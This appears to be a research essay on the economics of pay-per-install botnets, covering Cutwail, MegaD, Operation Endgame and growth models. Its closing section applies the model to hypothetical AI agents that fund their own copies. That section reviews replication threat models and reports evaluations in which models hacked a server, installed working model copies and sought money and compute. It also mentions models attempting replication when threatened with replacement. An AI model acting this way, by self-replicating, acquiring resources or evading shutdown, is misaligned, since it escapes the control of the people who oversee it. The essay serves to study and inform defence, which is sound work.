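Forum members reported that a botnet's population sometimes fell by 50 percent in a day. Statistics from Cutwail's servers give average bot lifespans of 8 to 168 days for the different customers who rented parts of the botnet, and 17 days for the customer with by far the most bots. Replacing half its bots every day would have used up 2.54 million new addresses in six weeks, and the records must cover much longer than that to show an average lifespan of 168 days. The forum reports probably describe bad days, or computers that were switched off. With a lifespan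 of 17 days, the operators would have had to buy the whole botnet 21 or 22 times a year, which would have cost about $34,000 a year at the Asian price or $325,000 at the US price.

The real cost was probably nearer the lower figure. India accounted for 38 percent of the addresses, and the researchers suggested that the operators may have chosen Indian computers because installs on them were cheap.

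Stone-Gross and colleagues put the gang's profit at $1.7 million to $4.2 million since June 2009. The lower figure equals what the 517 billion recorded messages would have earned at the forum's bulk rental price, so it appears to be revenue before costs. Installs would have cost about 2 percent of that figure at Asian prices and a little over a fifth at US prices.

A spammer also has a reason to buy newly infected computers before losing the old ones. Within six hours of coming online, about 75 percent of Cutwail's bots were on at least one of the blacklists that mail servers use to reject spam, and after about 18 hours, 90 percent were. A blacklisted computer was still infected, but its spam was less likely to arrive, and forum sellers charged more for IP addresses that were not yet blacklisted.

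Cutwail also spread malware for other people. Its spam distributed Bredolab, another loader, and the August 2010 shutdown greatly disrupted Bredolab as well. Bredolab installed other malware, and the security company NetWitness took this as evidence that Bredolab's operator either worked as an affiliate of PPI services or sold installs directly. Cutwail's spam therefore helped infect computers on which Cutwail's own operators could have bought installs. These records are not enough to work out what share of the botnet they paid for.

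### MegaD's sixteen days

MegaD, another spam botnet, sent a third of the world's spam at its peak. On 6 November 2009 the security company FireEye got MegaD's control servers shut down. The bots carried a list of spare domain names to try if the main ones failed. Computerwoche reported that FireEye claimed those names and pointed them at its own machines. MegaD's share of spam fell from 11.8 percent to less than 0.1 percent within days, according to the email security company MessageLabs.

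Cho, Caballero and colleagues, in *Insights from the Inside*, could track MegaD after the takedown because they had been imitating its bots since October. At least one server that supplied the text of the spam had survived. Its templates stayed the same for a week, then began to point to a new mail server on 13 November. Sixteen days after the takedown, MegaD was sending more spam than before.

The researchers considered two explanations. Surviving servers might have redirected the remaining bots to new controllers, or the owners might have had MegaD installed on fresh computers. They favoured the second explanation, because downloaders such as Piptea were already known to distribute MegaD and installs cost as little as $6 per thousand. At that price, a quarter of a million new bots would have cost $1,500.

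MegaD's simple design also supports this explanation. Stewart noted in *Superbotnets* that it could run for more than six months without changing the addresses of its controllers, which made the peer-to-peer control of botnets like Storm look like wasted effort. Bots whose only fallback was a list of domain names that FireEye now held would have had trouble finding new servers. But nobody observed a purchase, and the takedown was incomplete because a template server survived. Nobody knows how much of the recovery the owners bought.

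The week of silence may be the more useful finding. Cho and colleagues inferred that MegaD had no backup hosting and needed that week to set up new servers. If so, setting up servers was the slow part of the recovery. Bots could be replaced quickly if the services could supply them. Installs Market claimed to deliver 20,000 to 30,000 Asian installs a day, which would have been enough to replace all the bots in a botnet of Cutwail's size in four to six days.

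### Botnets that bought, spread or did both

Cutwail and MegaD did not spread by themselves, so their owners needed some other means of infecting each new computer. They plausibly bought nearly all their growth, but they could also have infected people through their own spam campaigns or websites, and the records do not rule this out for either botnet.

| Botnet | Evidence that someone bought installs | Other growth | Spending |
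|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | Only one server also ran its loader, Pushdo | Its spam infected computers with other malware | Estimated at $1,500 to $15,000 for each full replacement |
| MegaD | Distributed by downloaders such as Piptea | Old bots may have returned | Installs at $6 per thousand or more, total unknown |
| Rustock | Available from PPI services every day in August 2010 | Unknown | Unknown |
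| TDSS, the family that includes TDL4 | Delivered by InstallsCash in 2009 and milked in 2010 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Palevo | Milked in 2010 | Spread as a worm | Unknown |
| Koobface | Delivered by InstallsCash in 2009 | Spread by itself | Unknown |
| Conficker | None in the 2010 milking | Spread as a worm | None known |

*Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) calculates that installing ZeroAccess, a click-fraud botnet, on 140,000 computers would cost $13,090. This is the number of computers multiplied by 9.35 cents, the midpoint of the 2011 price range of $7 to $180 per thousand. At the ends of that range, the cost would be $980 or $25,200. The calculation assumes a buyer paying these prices and is not evidence that ZeroAccess's owners bought their installs.

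In the same model, the botnet earns up to $25 million a month, based on estimated losses to advertisers of $900,000 a day. Much of that money may never have reached the owners, but even if they received only 1 percent, replacing every computer once a month would have cost them about 5 percent of their income.

The cost of installs matters more for a less profitable botnet. Putman and colleagues also modelled a botnet of 30,000 computers that earned $26,000 a month from attacks that flood websites with traffic. Replacing all the computers once a month would cost $2,805. If they lasted three days instead of a month, replacements would cost $28,050 a month and the botnet would lose money. If replacement costs rose tenfold for a spam botnet in the same model, with 10,000 computers and revenue of $300,000 a month, they would still take only about 3 percent of its income.

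Self-propagating botnets avoid this cost, but they can be just as hard to remove. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* reported that investigators cut the virus Sality off from its operator on 31 August 2026. Europol had supported work against it since 2017. Sality's bots passed commands directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. Sality's owner used this more elaborate design to protect existing bots, while the owners of a botnet like MegaD could use a simple program and buy installs on more computers when they needed them.

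### The argument for targeting services

Most takedowns only cut a botnet off from its control servers. Caballero and colleagues argued that even if defenders cleaned every infected computer, the botmaster could return to business with modest payments to one or more PPI services. The cleanup would cost defenders a great deal, while the botmaster could replace the computers for pennies each.

The researchers therefore thought PPI services made better targets. Many malware owners used the same services, and there seemed to be far fewer services than malware families, so closing one service would hurt many clients. But they expected that criminals could easily recreate a closed service elsewhere, so they concluded that the focus should be on identifying and arresting its operators.

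Cutwail's history supports the first part of this argument. According to Stone-Gross and colleagues, two hosting companies that Cutwail relied on closed, one in 2008 and one in 2009, and FireEye's takedown attempt in 2010 reduced its spam for several weeks. The botnet reached its estimated peak, 46.5 percent of all spam, in May 2009, after the first closure. *Master of Puppets* (2015), an analysis of its source code, described it as one of the largest spam botnets between 2007 and 2012, so it also outlasted the August 2010 shutdown.

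The claim that services make a better target for takedowns is weaker. Rossow and colleagues identified 23 downloaders, so clients had many alternatives, and a client that already buys from two suppliers can move its orders when one closes, perhaps at a higher price.

The effect of a higher price depends on the client's income. If the loss of several services had raised Cutwail's costs tenfold, replacing the whole botnet at the Asian price would have cost about $16,000 every 17 days, against rental income of about $67,000 at the lower estimate. Cutwail would have survived, but the modelled botnet for flooding attacks would have closed.

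### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that Europol supports, comes closest to a test of this argument. Crouse's *International Malware Takedown Seized 100+ Servers* (2024) reported that in the first phase, from 27 to 29 May 2024, police made four arrests in Ukraine and Armenia and took more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains from the criminals. The police targeted droppers, also called loaders, including IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee and Trickbot. The Record's *Over 100 malware servers shut down in 'largest ever' operation against botnets* reported links between these programs and at least 15 ransomware groups.

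The police had targeted programs that deliver other people's malware, in line with the 2011 recommendation. Of these, Europol described only SmokeLoader as a pay-per-install botnet. Customers bought access to infected computers from its operator, known as "Superstar", and used it to record keystrokes, spy through webcams, mine cryptocurrency and deploy ransomware, according to The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests Five SmokeLoader Clients* (2025).

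Superstar also kept a database of those customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame Continues with Smokeloader Customer Arrests* reported that it held their names and contact details. Police seized the database in May 2024 and used it to match online names to real people. In April 2025 they announced five arrests, according to SecurityWeek's *Europol Targets Customers of Smokeloader Pay-Per-Install Botnet*. Other customers faced house searches, arrest warrants or visits from officers.

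Seizing a PPI service's servers has an advantage that Caballero and colleagues did not mention. Seizing one botnet's servers may identify its owner, but a PPI service has to keep accounts for its clients, so its servers can identify people who run many separate criminal businesses. Clients can't easily judge this risk because they do not know what records a service keeps. It is unknown whether the arrests frightened other buyers away from the market. Five people is a small number compared with the hundreds of affiliates that a single service has claimed.

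PrivateLoader had also been delivering SmokeLoader, so Superstar, or someone else using SmokeLoader, was getting computers from another PPI service. The police announcements of the main Endgame phases do not list PrivateLoader as a target, although it was still in use a few months before the first phase.

Later phases of Operation Endgame targeted a wider range of malware. In May 2025 the police went after other loaders and what Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* called the "successor groups" of the programs hit a year earlier. Riehle (2025) gives the totals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* describes the November 2025 action against the password stealer Rhadamanthys, the Elysium botnet and VenomRAT, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

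In June 2026, law enforcement acted against StealC, a password stealer, and Amadey, a loader that often delivered it, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). This followed an action against SocGholish, a network of hacked websites offering fake browser updates. The latest phase, in November 2026, targeted StealC again, according to Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers*.

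| Phase | Main targets | Seized or frozen | Arrests and charges | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | Over 100 servers, over 2,000 domains | Four arrests | Police targeted Bumblebee and Trickbot again in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | SmokeLoader's customers | Used the database from May 2024 | Five arrests, other searches and warrants | No measurement of SmokeLoader's activity |
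| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, Trickbot, WarmCookie | About 300 servers, 650 domains, €3.5 million in cryptocurrency | 20 people charged, with international warrants | DanaBot had returned by November 2025 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,025 servers, 20 domains | One arrest, in Greece | One security company saw no slowdown in attacks |
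| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains, over €41 million in cryptocurrency | Microsoft sued alleged operators and affiliates | StealC was running again by November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains | No arrests announced | Too recent |

### How long the effects lasted

The counts of servers and domains measure police work, and they are higher for a botnet that uses many cheap servers than for one that uses a few good ones. The number of computers still under criminal control would be a better measure, but the announcements rarely give figures for both before and after an action.

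Microsoft linked more than 140,000 infected computers to StealC and Amadey in the first two weeks of May 2026. During the June action, it identified over 18,000 victims' computers, about one-eighth of the May figure, and cut off the criminals' control of them. The other computers may have lost contact with their controllers when the servers went down, but uncleaned computers can still carry malware from another client.

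By November StealC's operators had moved part of their business to a hosting company that ignored complaints, and police took down another 102 of its servers. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) described this as a continuation of the June work. The November seizure produced logins from more than 40,000 victims of three malware operations. That figure can't be compared with Microsoft's 140,000, because some of the victims may have lost their passwords long before June. StealC was evidently still running five months after the June action, though the action may have made the business smaller.

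DanaBot also resurfaced within about six months of a takedown, and could have done so within weeks. Team Cymru's *Inside DanaBot’s Infrastructure* described about 150 active control servers before the May 2025 action, and by November 2025 TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* counted DanaBot among the networks that had resurfaced. DanaBot had been a client of PrivateLoader in 2021 and 2022, so its operators or customers knew how to buy installs, but nobody has shown that they did so to recover.

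TechTarget reported that Microsoft nearly eliminated the Trickbot botnet in 2020 and that its operators quickly restored it. PrivateLoader was delivering Trickbot in November 2021, so somebody still used paid distribution a year after the takedown, but that is too late to explain the quick recovery. Police took action against Trickbot in May 2024 and May 2025.

These cases fit the prediction that criminals will rebuild, but they do not show that cheap installs were the reason. A loader's operators also keep their source code, customers and skills after losing their servers. Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) noted in *Marked for Disruption* that takedowns have had mixed success and that very little is known about how malware delivery operations respond to them.

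Closing loaders also leaves attackers other ways in. Arete, which helps victims of cyberattacks, thought the November 2025 phase made stolen passwords much harder to get but did not appear to have slowed the attackers. The ransomware group Akira, for example, had been getting into companies through flaws in their remote-access equipment. A criminal who wants to extort one large company may not need paid installs, while a spammer who needs 100,000 computers has fewer alternatives. Attacks on PPI services should therefore disrupt spam, password theft and click fraud more than ransomware.

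Operation Endgame's organisers now say they aim to disrupt the whole chain. The campaign's site calls this "targeting the cybercrime 'assembly line'" and gives the joint action against Amadey and StealC as an example. Separate criminals had developed the two programs, but investigators found that both relied on the same infrastructure, which allowed Microsoft to treat them as a single conspiracy in its lawsuit. Such sharing supports the view that there are fewer suppliers to attack than malware families. Google's action against XCPE likewise hit both the supplier and its clients' control domains.

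A rise in the price of installs would be the most direct sign that closing services had hurt the market. Ruzki's price of $1,000 for a thousand US installs dates from before Endgame, and the 2025 average from CloudSEK's records is too uncertain to compare with it. If the price did rise, clients who earn a lot from each victim could probably pay it, and those who earn only a few cents from each computer would leave first.

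The police have found it much easier to follow the advice about services than the advice about people. The phases in the table account for nearly 2,000 servers and ten arrests. After the first phase, eight fugitives were added to Europe's most wanted list, according to the German broadcaster DW. International warrants were issued for the 20 people charged in 2025. An operator who loses the servers but stays free can rent new ones and resume selling.

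## A model of bought growth beside contagion

A tenfold rise in install prices would probably have left Cutwail in business but put a botnet that made its money from flooding attacks out of business. Simple growth equations show why, and they also let us compare bought growth with the spread of worms, whose owners pay nothing for installs. Each equation gives dI/dt, the daily change in the number of infected computers.

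| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Infected computers that one botmaster controls |
| t | Time, in days |
| N | All computers that the malware could infect |
| β | Computers that one infected computer infects per day while nearly all others are uninfected |
| δ | Removal rate, so that 1/δ is the mean lifetime of an infection |
| B | Money the botmaster spends on installs per day |
| p | Price of one install |
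| r | Money that one infected computer earns per day |
| s | Share of those earnings that the botmaster spends on installs |

### Contagion

For malware that spreads by itself, the equation is

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − δI

The term βI(1 − I/N) is the number of new infections per day. Each infected computer could infect β others a day, but only a fraction 1 − I/N of computers are still uninfected. The term δI is the number of computers the botmaster loses per day.

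While I is small compared with N, the equation is close to dI/dt = (β − δ)I, so I grows only if β/δ exceeds 1. That ratio is how many others each infected computer infects while it stays infected. If it infects 0.1 others a day for 30 days, the ratio is 3, and I grows until infections and removals balance at N(1 − δ/β), which is two thirds of the computers. If it infects 0.03 a day over the same period, the ratio is 0.9 and the outbreak dies out.

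Epidemiologists call this the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), because a cleaned computer can catch the malware again. *Decay towards the overall-healthy state in SIS epidemics on networks* (Van Mieghem, 2013) traces the threshold to work by Kermack and McKendrick in 1927. Below the threshold, the infection disappears exponentially fast. Above it, on almost all networks, the average time until the last infection disappears grows exponentially with the number of computers, so a large outbreak practically never ends by chance. The simple ratio holds only if every infected computer can reach every other computer, because on a sparser network the threshold also depends on the pattern of connections.

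*Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) compares epidemic models with the behaviour of real malware. The researchers recorded 15 traces of WannaCry, a worm that hit more than 200,000 computers, by running a vulnerable version of Windows in a virtual environment. Infected computers paused for irregular periods between attacks, and a model with an added "dormant" state fitted the traces better than SIS and two other standard models.

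This counts against the contagion equation as a description of how fast a worm spreads. The threshold stays the same, because in their model a dormant computer always becomes active again and only active computers recover. Each infected computer therefore spends the same total time attacking others, but over a longer period. The traces cover one local network, where every machine can scan every other, so they are weak evidence about spread across the internet.

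Removal may also have barely begun in a worm's first days. *Transient Dynamics of Epidemic Spreading and Its Mitigation on Large Networks* (2019) recommends modeling this period without removal, because no cure is ready yet. With δ near zero, almost any worm grows at first, even one that would die out once antivirus companies caught up.

### A fixed budget

A botmaster who spends B a day at price p buys B/p installs a day, so

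dI/dt = B/p − δI

Growth stops when purchases equal losses, at I = B/(pδ). Starting from nothing, the number of computers after t days is

I = (B/(pδ))(1 − e^(−δt))

If bots last 30 days on average, the botnet reaches half its final size in 21 days and 90 percent in 69 days, whatever the budget.

This equation has no threshold, so even a budget of $1 a day at 18 cents an install would support about 167 computers for as long as the money lasted. If defenders cleaned every computer, the botmaster would start again at B/p installs the next day. Caballero and colleagues also noted that malware owners who buy installs can distribute it whenever they like, whereas a campaign that relies on tricking people needs careful design and timing.

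The buyer pays once for each computer, whereas the operator of a program that ran on rented machines would have to keep paying for them.

Epidemiologists have used the same mathematics to model populations where infected people keep arriving from elsewhere. Uggenti and McCluskey (2018), in *Global stability for infectious disease models that include immigration of infected individuals*, found that such a population has no disease-free equilibrium and therefore no basic reproduction number, the quantity that β/δ represents above. Their model always settles at the same level of infection, wherever it starts. Brauer and Van Den Driessche, in *Models for transmission of disease with immigration of infectives*, reached the same result for a disease that gives no immunity. Van Mieghem included a version for networks in which each computer can also become infected spontaneously at a small constant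 rate, so the infection can return after it has died out.

Banerjee, Chatterjee and Shakkottai (2013), in *Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents*, seem to contradict this. They added an outside source of infection to contagion on a network and found that, when the source had a constant rate, a weak epidemic still died out in a time that did not depend on the size of the network.

The disagreement comes mostly from the assumption that the outside source stops when no computer is infected, but a botmaster with money left has no reason to stop then. The result also concerns how the time changes as the network grows, and that time can still be very long. If a service delivers thousands of installs a day, the chance that every infected computer disappears before the next delivery is negligible.

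A botmaster may prefer to stop growing before the money runs out. *Optimal Attack Strategies in a Dynamic Botnet Defense Model* (Shang, 2012) combines contagion and the botmaster's own recruitment in one equation and calculates the botmaster's optimal policy, which is to recruit at full effort until the infected share of the network reaches a certain level, then do just enough to hold it there, and stop if it rises above it. Beyond that level, the added risk of getting caught outweighs the benefit of more computers.

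In Shang's equation, recruitment also slows as uninfected computers run out. The term B/p leaves this out, which matters little for a botnet of 100,000 but would matter for one that held a large share of the computers the sellers could reach. Shang chose the values for his example and did not fit them to any botnet, so the model supports the idea of a voluntary limit but does not show where real botmasters set it.

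### Reinvestment

A botnet can also pay for its own growth. If each computer earns r a day and the botmaster spends a share s of that on installs, each computer buys sr/p new ones a day, and

dI/dt = (sr/p − δ)I

The botnet grows only if sr/(pδ) exceeds 1. A computer earns r/δ over its whole infection, and the reinvested part of those earnings, sr/δ, must exceed p, the price of replacing the computer.

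Suppose, with invented figures, that a computer earns 1 cent a day for 30 days and an install costs 10 cents. A botmaster who reinvests half the earnings spends 15 cents per computer, enough for 1.5 installs, and the botnet doubles about every 42 days. If the botmaster reinvests 30 percent, each computer pays for only 0.9 of a replacement and the botnet shrinks. The botnet grows only if the botmaster reinvests more than a third of the earnings.

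This equation has the same form as early contagion, with sr/p in place of β. Buying installs replaces a worm's scanning, and growth is exponential in both cases. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar effect when they let the outside source grow in proportion to the number of infected computers. Its rate then added to that of contagion, and the two together could sustain an epidemic that neither would sustain alone. Their proof gives a condition that is sufficient for this but not always necessary.

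In the simple equations, a botnet that grows by both contagion and purchase expands when (β + sr/p)/δ > 1. A worm with β/δ of 0.6 would die out by itself, and so would a botnet whose purchases replaced only half its losses. Together, contagion and purchases at these rates would add 1.1 computers for each one lost, and the botnet would grow. This may matter for families such as Palevo, a worm that PPI services also distributed, though nobody has measured its two rates.

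Outside money also supports a larger botnet if the botnet reinvests some of its earnings. With an outside budget B on top of reinvestment, a botnet below the threshold settles at a size of B/(pδ − sr). If reinvested earnings pay for 80 percent of its replacements, it ends up five times as large as the budget alone would support.

A botnet that depends entirely on reinvestment has no income once it has lost all its computers. Its botmaster must find seed money before it can grow again.

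### When the price rises with volume

At a constant price, reinvestment leads to endless growth, which is impossible because services have a limited daily supply. The simplest way to include this is to let the price rise in a straight line with the daily order:

p = p₀(1 + q/K)

Here q is the number of installs bought per day, p₀ is the price of a small order, and K is the daily volume at which the price is twice p₀.

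If the price starts at 10 cents an install and rises to 20 cents at 20,000 installs a day, a daily budget of $1,000 buys about 7,300 installs and $4,000 buys 20,000. Four times the money brings only about 2.7 times the installs. For very large budgets, installs grow only as the square root of spending.

The reinvesting botnet now stops growing at

I = (K/δ)(sr/(p₀δ) − 1)

With the earnings, lifetime and 50 percent share from the earlier example, this comes to 300,000 computers. The botnet then spends half its daily income of $3,000 on 10,000 installs at 15 cents each, which replace the computers it loses that day. The condition for growing from small numbers is the same as before, with p₀ as the price.

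The straight line is not based on data, and some sellers gave discounts for large orders. If discounts apply first, a botnet could have a critical size, below which it would shrink and above which it would grow. In the same example, a botmaster who paid 18 cents an install on small orders would replace only 0.83 computers for each one lost, while one who paid a bulk price of 12 cents would replace 1.25. How quickly higher prices draw in more affiliates is also unknown.

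### An illustrative botnet of 100,000 computers

Suppose a botmaster wants to keep 100,000 infected computers and each stays infected for 30 days on average. The botnet loses about 3,333 computers a day and needs the same number of installs to replace them. The table uses the lowest and highest prices from 2011 and ruzki's US price from 2022.

| Price per thousand | Cost of the first 100,000 | Replacements per day | Break-even earnings per computer per day |
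|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $700 | About $23 | 0.023 cents |
| $180 | $18,000 | $600 | 0.6 cents |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | About $3,333 | 3.3 cents |

Break-even earnings per infected machine are pδ a day, the price of an install divided by the lifetime of the infection in days. This covers replacements but not servers, programming or repacking. If the botmaster reinvests everything, the botnet grows when earnings exceed pδ. The threshold doubles for a botmaster who reinvests half, to 1.2 cents a day at $180 per thousand installs and a 30-day lifetime.

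The result depends heavily on how long bots last. Cutwail's largest customer kept bots for 17 days on average. With that lifetime, the same botnet would need about 5,900 installs a day, and its break-even earnings at $180 per thousand installs would rise from 0.6 cents to about 1.1 cents per bot per day.

Estimates of what a computer earns vary much more than that. The monthly revenues that Putman and colleagues used imply about 3 cents a day for each computer in the flooding botnet and $1 for each in the spam botnet. On the lower estimate, Cutwail earned about 3 cents a day for each internet address online by renting out its bots. Putman and colleagues' spam figure is about thirty times Cutwail's, partly because it counts sales of the advertised medicines rather than what spammers paid for the botnet.

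All these figures exceed the break-even level at $180 per thousand. At $1,000, the flooding botnet and Cutwail would both have lost money, although neither needed computers in the United States. Putman and colleagues also cite a case study of the Mirai botnet, which found that a botnet of desktop computers costs more to maintain than flooding attacks bring in. Their own calculation shows a profit for such a botnet, but they assumed, without measurements, that every computer needs replacing once a month, which is the same as the 30-day lifetime assumed here.

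### Where the equations lack data

A constant removal rate implies that a computer infected for two months is as likely to drop out tomorrow as one infected yesterday. Real losses may come in waves, for example when an antivirus company learns to recognise a program and removes it from thousands of computers at once. This may be what happened to forum members who reported losing half a botnet in a day. Installing many programs on a computer should also raise its removal rate.

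Removal and replacement are not always independent either. Restarting a device removes Mirai, but Putman and colleagues pointed out that the botmaster can keep a list of past victims and infect the same device again almost immediately. They still counted each reinfection at the full price of an install in their estimate, and called this part of it speculation. For such a botnet, the removal rate could be very high and the cost of replacement close to zero.

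The equations also assume steady daily earnings, which suits spam, click fraud and proxy services. But someone who steals banking passwords may take everything of value in the first hour. In one bank-fraud case that Putman and colleagues included, criminals took $47 million from 30,000 victims in two and a half months, or nearly $1,600 each. If v is the value of one victim, such a thief makes money when v exceeds p and can expand when sv exceeds p, and how long the infection lasts hardly matters.

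No source gives s, the share of earnings that botmasters spend on installs, so it is unknown whether any botnet grew by reinvesting its earnings rather than by spending its owner's other income.

### What defenders can change

The table applies four measures to the earlier examples: the worm with a ratio of 3, the botnet of 100,000 computers that a budget of $600 a day supports, and the reinvesting botnet that replaces 1.5 computers for each one lost, with prices held constant.

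| Measure | Worm, share of all computers infected | Fixed budget, computers | Reinvestment, replacements per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two thirds | 100,000 | 1.5 (grows) |
| Immunise half of all computers | One sixth | 100,000, unless the price rises | 1.5, unless the price rises |
| Halve the lifetime of infections | One third | 50,000 | 0.75 (shrinks) |
| Double the price of installs | Two thirds | 50,000 | 0.75 (shrinks) |
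| Halve the budget or earnings | Two thirds | 50,000 | 0.75 (shrinks) |

Immunising a computer, for instance by fixing the flaw that a worm uses, also protects the computers that computer would have infected. The worm in the table would die out if owners immunised two thirds of all computers. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) includes vaccination in a more detailed epidemic model, derives the threshold, and ranks the parameters by how strongly they affect it. The paper calibrates its model with infection counts for Windows malware, so it does not test bought growth.

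When a computer is immunised, a buyer of installs loses only that computer and buys another elsewhere. Immunisation can still hurt buyers if affiliates have to work harder for each install and charge more. But many affiliates trick people into running a file, which patching a software flaw doesn't prevent. There are no measurements of how patching changes install prices.

Shortening infections is the only measure in the table that directly weakens all three kinds of growth. Against a buyer with a fixed budget, doubling the removal rate has the same effect as doubling the price, because the size of the botnet depends on the product of the two. The reinvesting botnet loses half its computers in about 42 days if the removal rate doubles and in about 83 days if the price doubles. Neither measure does much harm to a thief who makes several dollars from each victim in the first hour.

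Defenders can raise the effective price of installs without closing any service. If one in five installs goes to a decoy computer that earns the botmaster nothing, a price of $180 per thousand becomes $225 per thousand useful computers. Shang mentions work by Li, Liao and Striegel on how such decoys, called honeypots, deter profit-seeking botmasters. Botmasters would presumably respond by trying to detect the decoys. *A game theoretical approach for finding optimal strategies* models this kind of contest on top of an SIS epidemic, in which the botmaster seeks profit and computer users choose how hard to defend themselves.

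Cutting off money has no effect on a worm that is already spreading, but a botnet that depends on purchases starts shrinking as soon as they stop. If its computers stay infected for 30 days on average, it loses half of them every 21 days. Defenders can reduce what the infected computers earn, for example by blocking spam or refusing payment for fraudulent clicks, or they can seize the botmaster's savings. Seizing savings would not slow a botnet whose earnings already cover the purchase of replacements.

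Savings matter most after a takedown that disconnects every computer. A worm can recover from a single surviving computer, though at the rates used here it would need nearly six months to reach 100,000. A buyer spending $600 a day would have 50,000 computers in 21 days. One with $18,000 in savings could replace all 100,000 as fast as the services could deliver them, a speed consistent with MegaD's return in sixteen days. A botmaster who had been living on the botnet's earnings, and who lost the savings in the same operation, would have no money to replace the computers.

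## How far the case stands in for AI agents that fund their own copies

A botnet that reinvests its earnings grows when the income from each infected computer is enough to buy more than one replacement. A self-funding AI agent, a hypothetical system that spends the money it earns on computing power to run more copies of itself, could grow in the same way. Its copies would run on rented computers, and its income would limit how many it could add, as a pay-per-install client's budget limits how many installs it can buy.

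*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces the idea to May 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described "self-proliferation", in which an AI system earns revenue, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and uses the copies to earn more. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced "rogue replication" as a separate threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reviews this earlier work.

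*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how an agent could fund its own copies. In that account, the agent first has to break even, with expected income that covers the model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. It can then survive the loss of individual copies if it starts new ones faster than defenders remove them. Qu and colleagues treat these as separate stages, but the surplus left after running costs determines how many copies the agent can afford to start.

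They mention botnets only in passing, as something that began on the fringe and had lasting effects. No published work appears to compare self-funding agents with PPI, so this comparison is new and untested. It does address a complaint in the sceptical essay *Root Cause* that people who fear AI replication rarely consider the economics or look at similar autonomous systems.

### Which steps models can manage

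In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent can obtain money and computing power, obtain a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), set up a copy on a new computer, and keep it running. The RepliBench paper reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That is a generous measure, and the tests scored each step separately.

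The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the replication tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, which included passing simplified identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud company. They struggled to set up copies and keep them running. The institute thought models were still unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions.

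These results suggest that buying is easier for models than copying, which would favour growth by purchase. But passing a simplified test of obtaining money is much easier than earning the steady income that growth requires.

Air and colleagues tested the whole copying process in 2026 by instructing agents to break into a deliberately weak server and install a working model there. Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they installed the open model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

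| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | 6% | 6% |
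| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This matters most for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B, which each refused more than half the time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B made a chain of three copies on rented machines in different countries within 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help.

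An agent that rents a server doesn't need to break into it, but renting would remove less than half of the failures. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it didn't refuse and finished with a working copy in 19 percent, so more runs failed after the break-in than before it. An earlier test was closer to renting. Air and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, had direct access to the target and copied itself in 70 percent of attempts.

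None of these tests covered the whole sequence of earning money, renting a computer and setting up a copy that could earn its own money. They also measured what models can do when told to. The institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, although Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried it under staged pressure, such as the threat of replacement.

### What agents have earned

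Earning money is probably the hardest step. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, in which leading agents completed about 2.5 percent of the work acceptably. Newer models probably do better. Qu and colleagues also cite a developer's claim that his agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts.

Several people tried in 2026 to make agents support themselves:

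- **Automaton.** Its developer, Sigil Wen, announced an agent that starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, pays its own running costs and stops when the money runs out. If it makes a profit, it can create a copy and put money in the copy's wallet, Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains. The article describes this design but gives no earnings.
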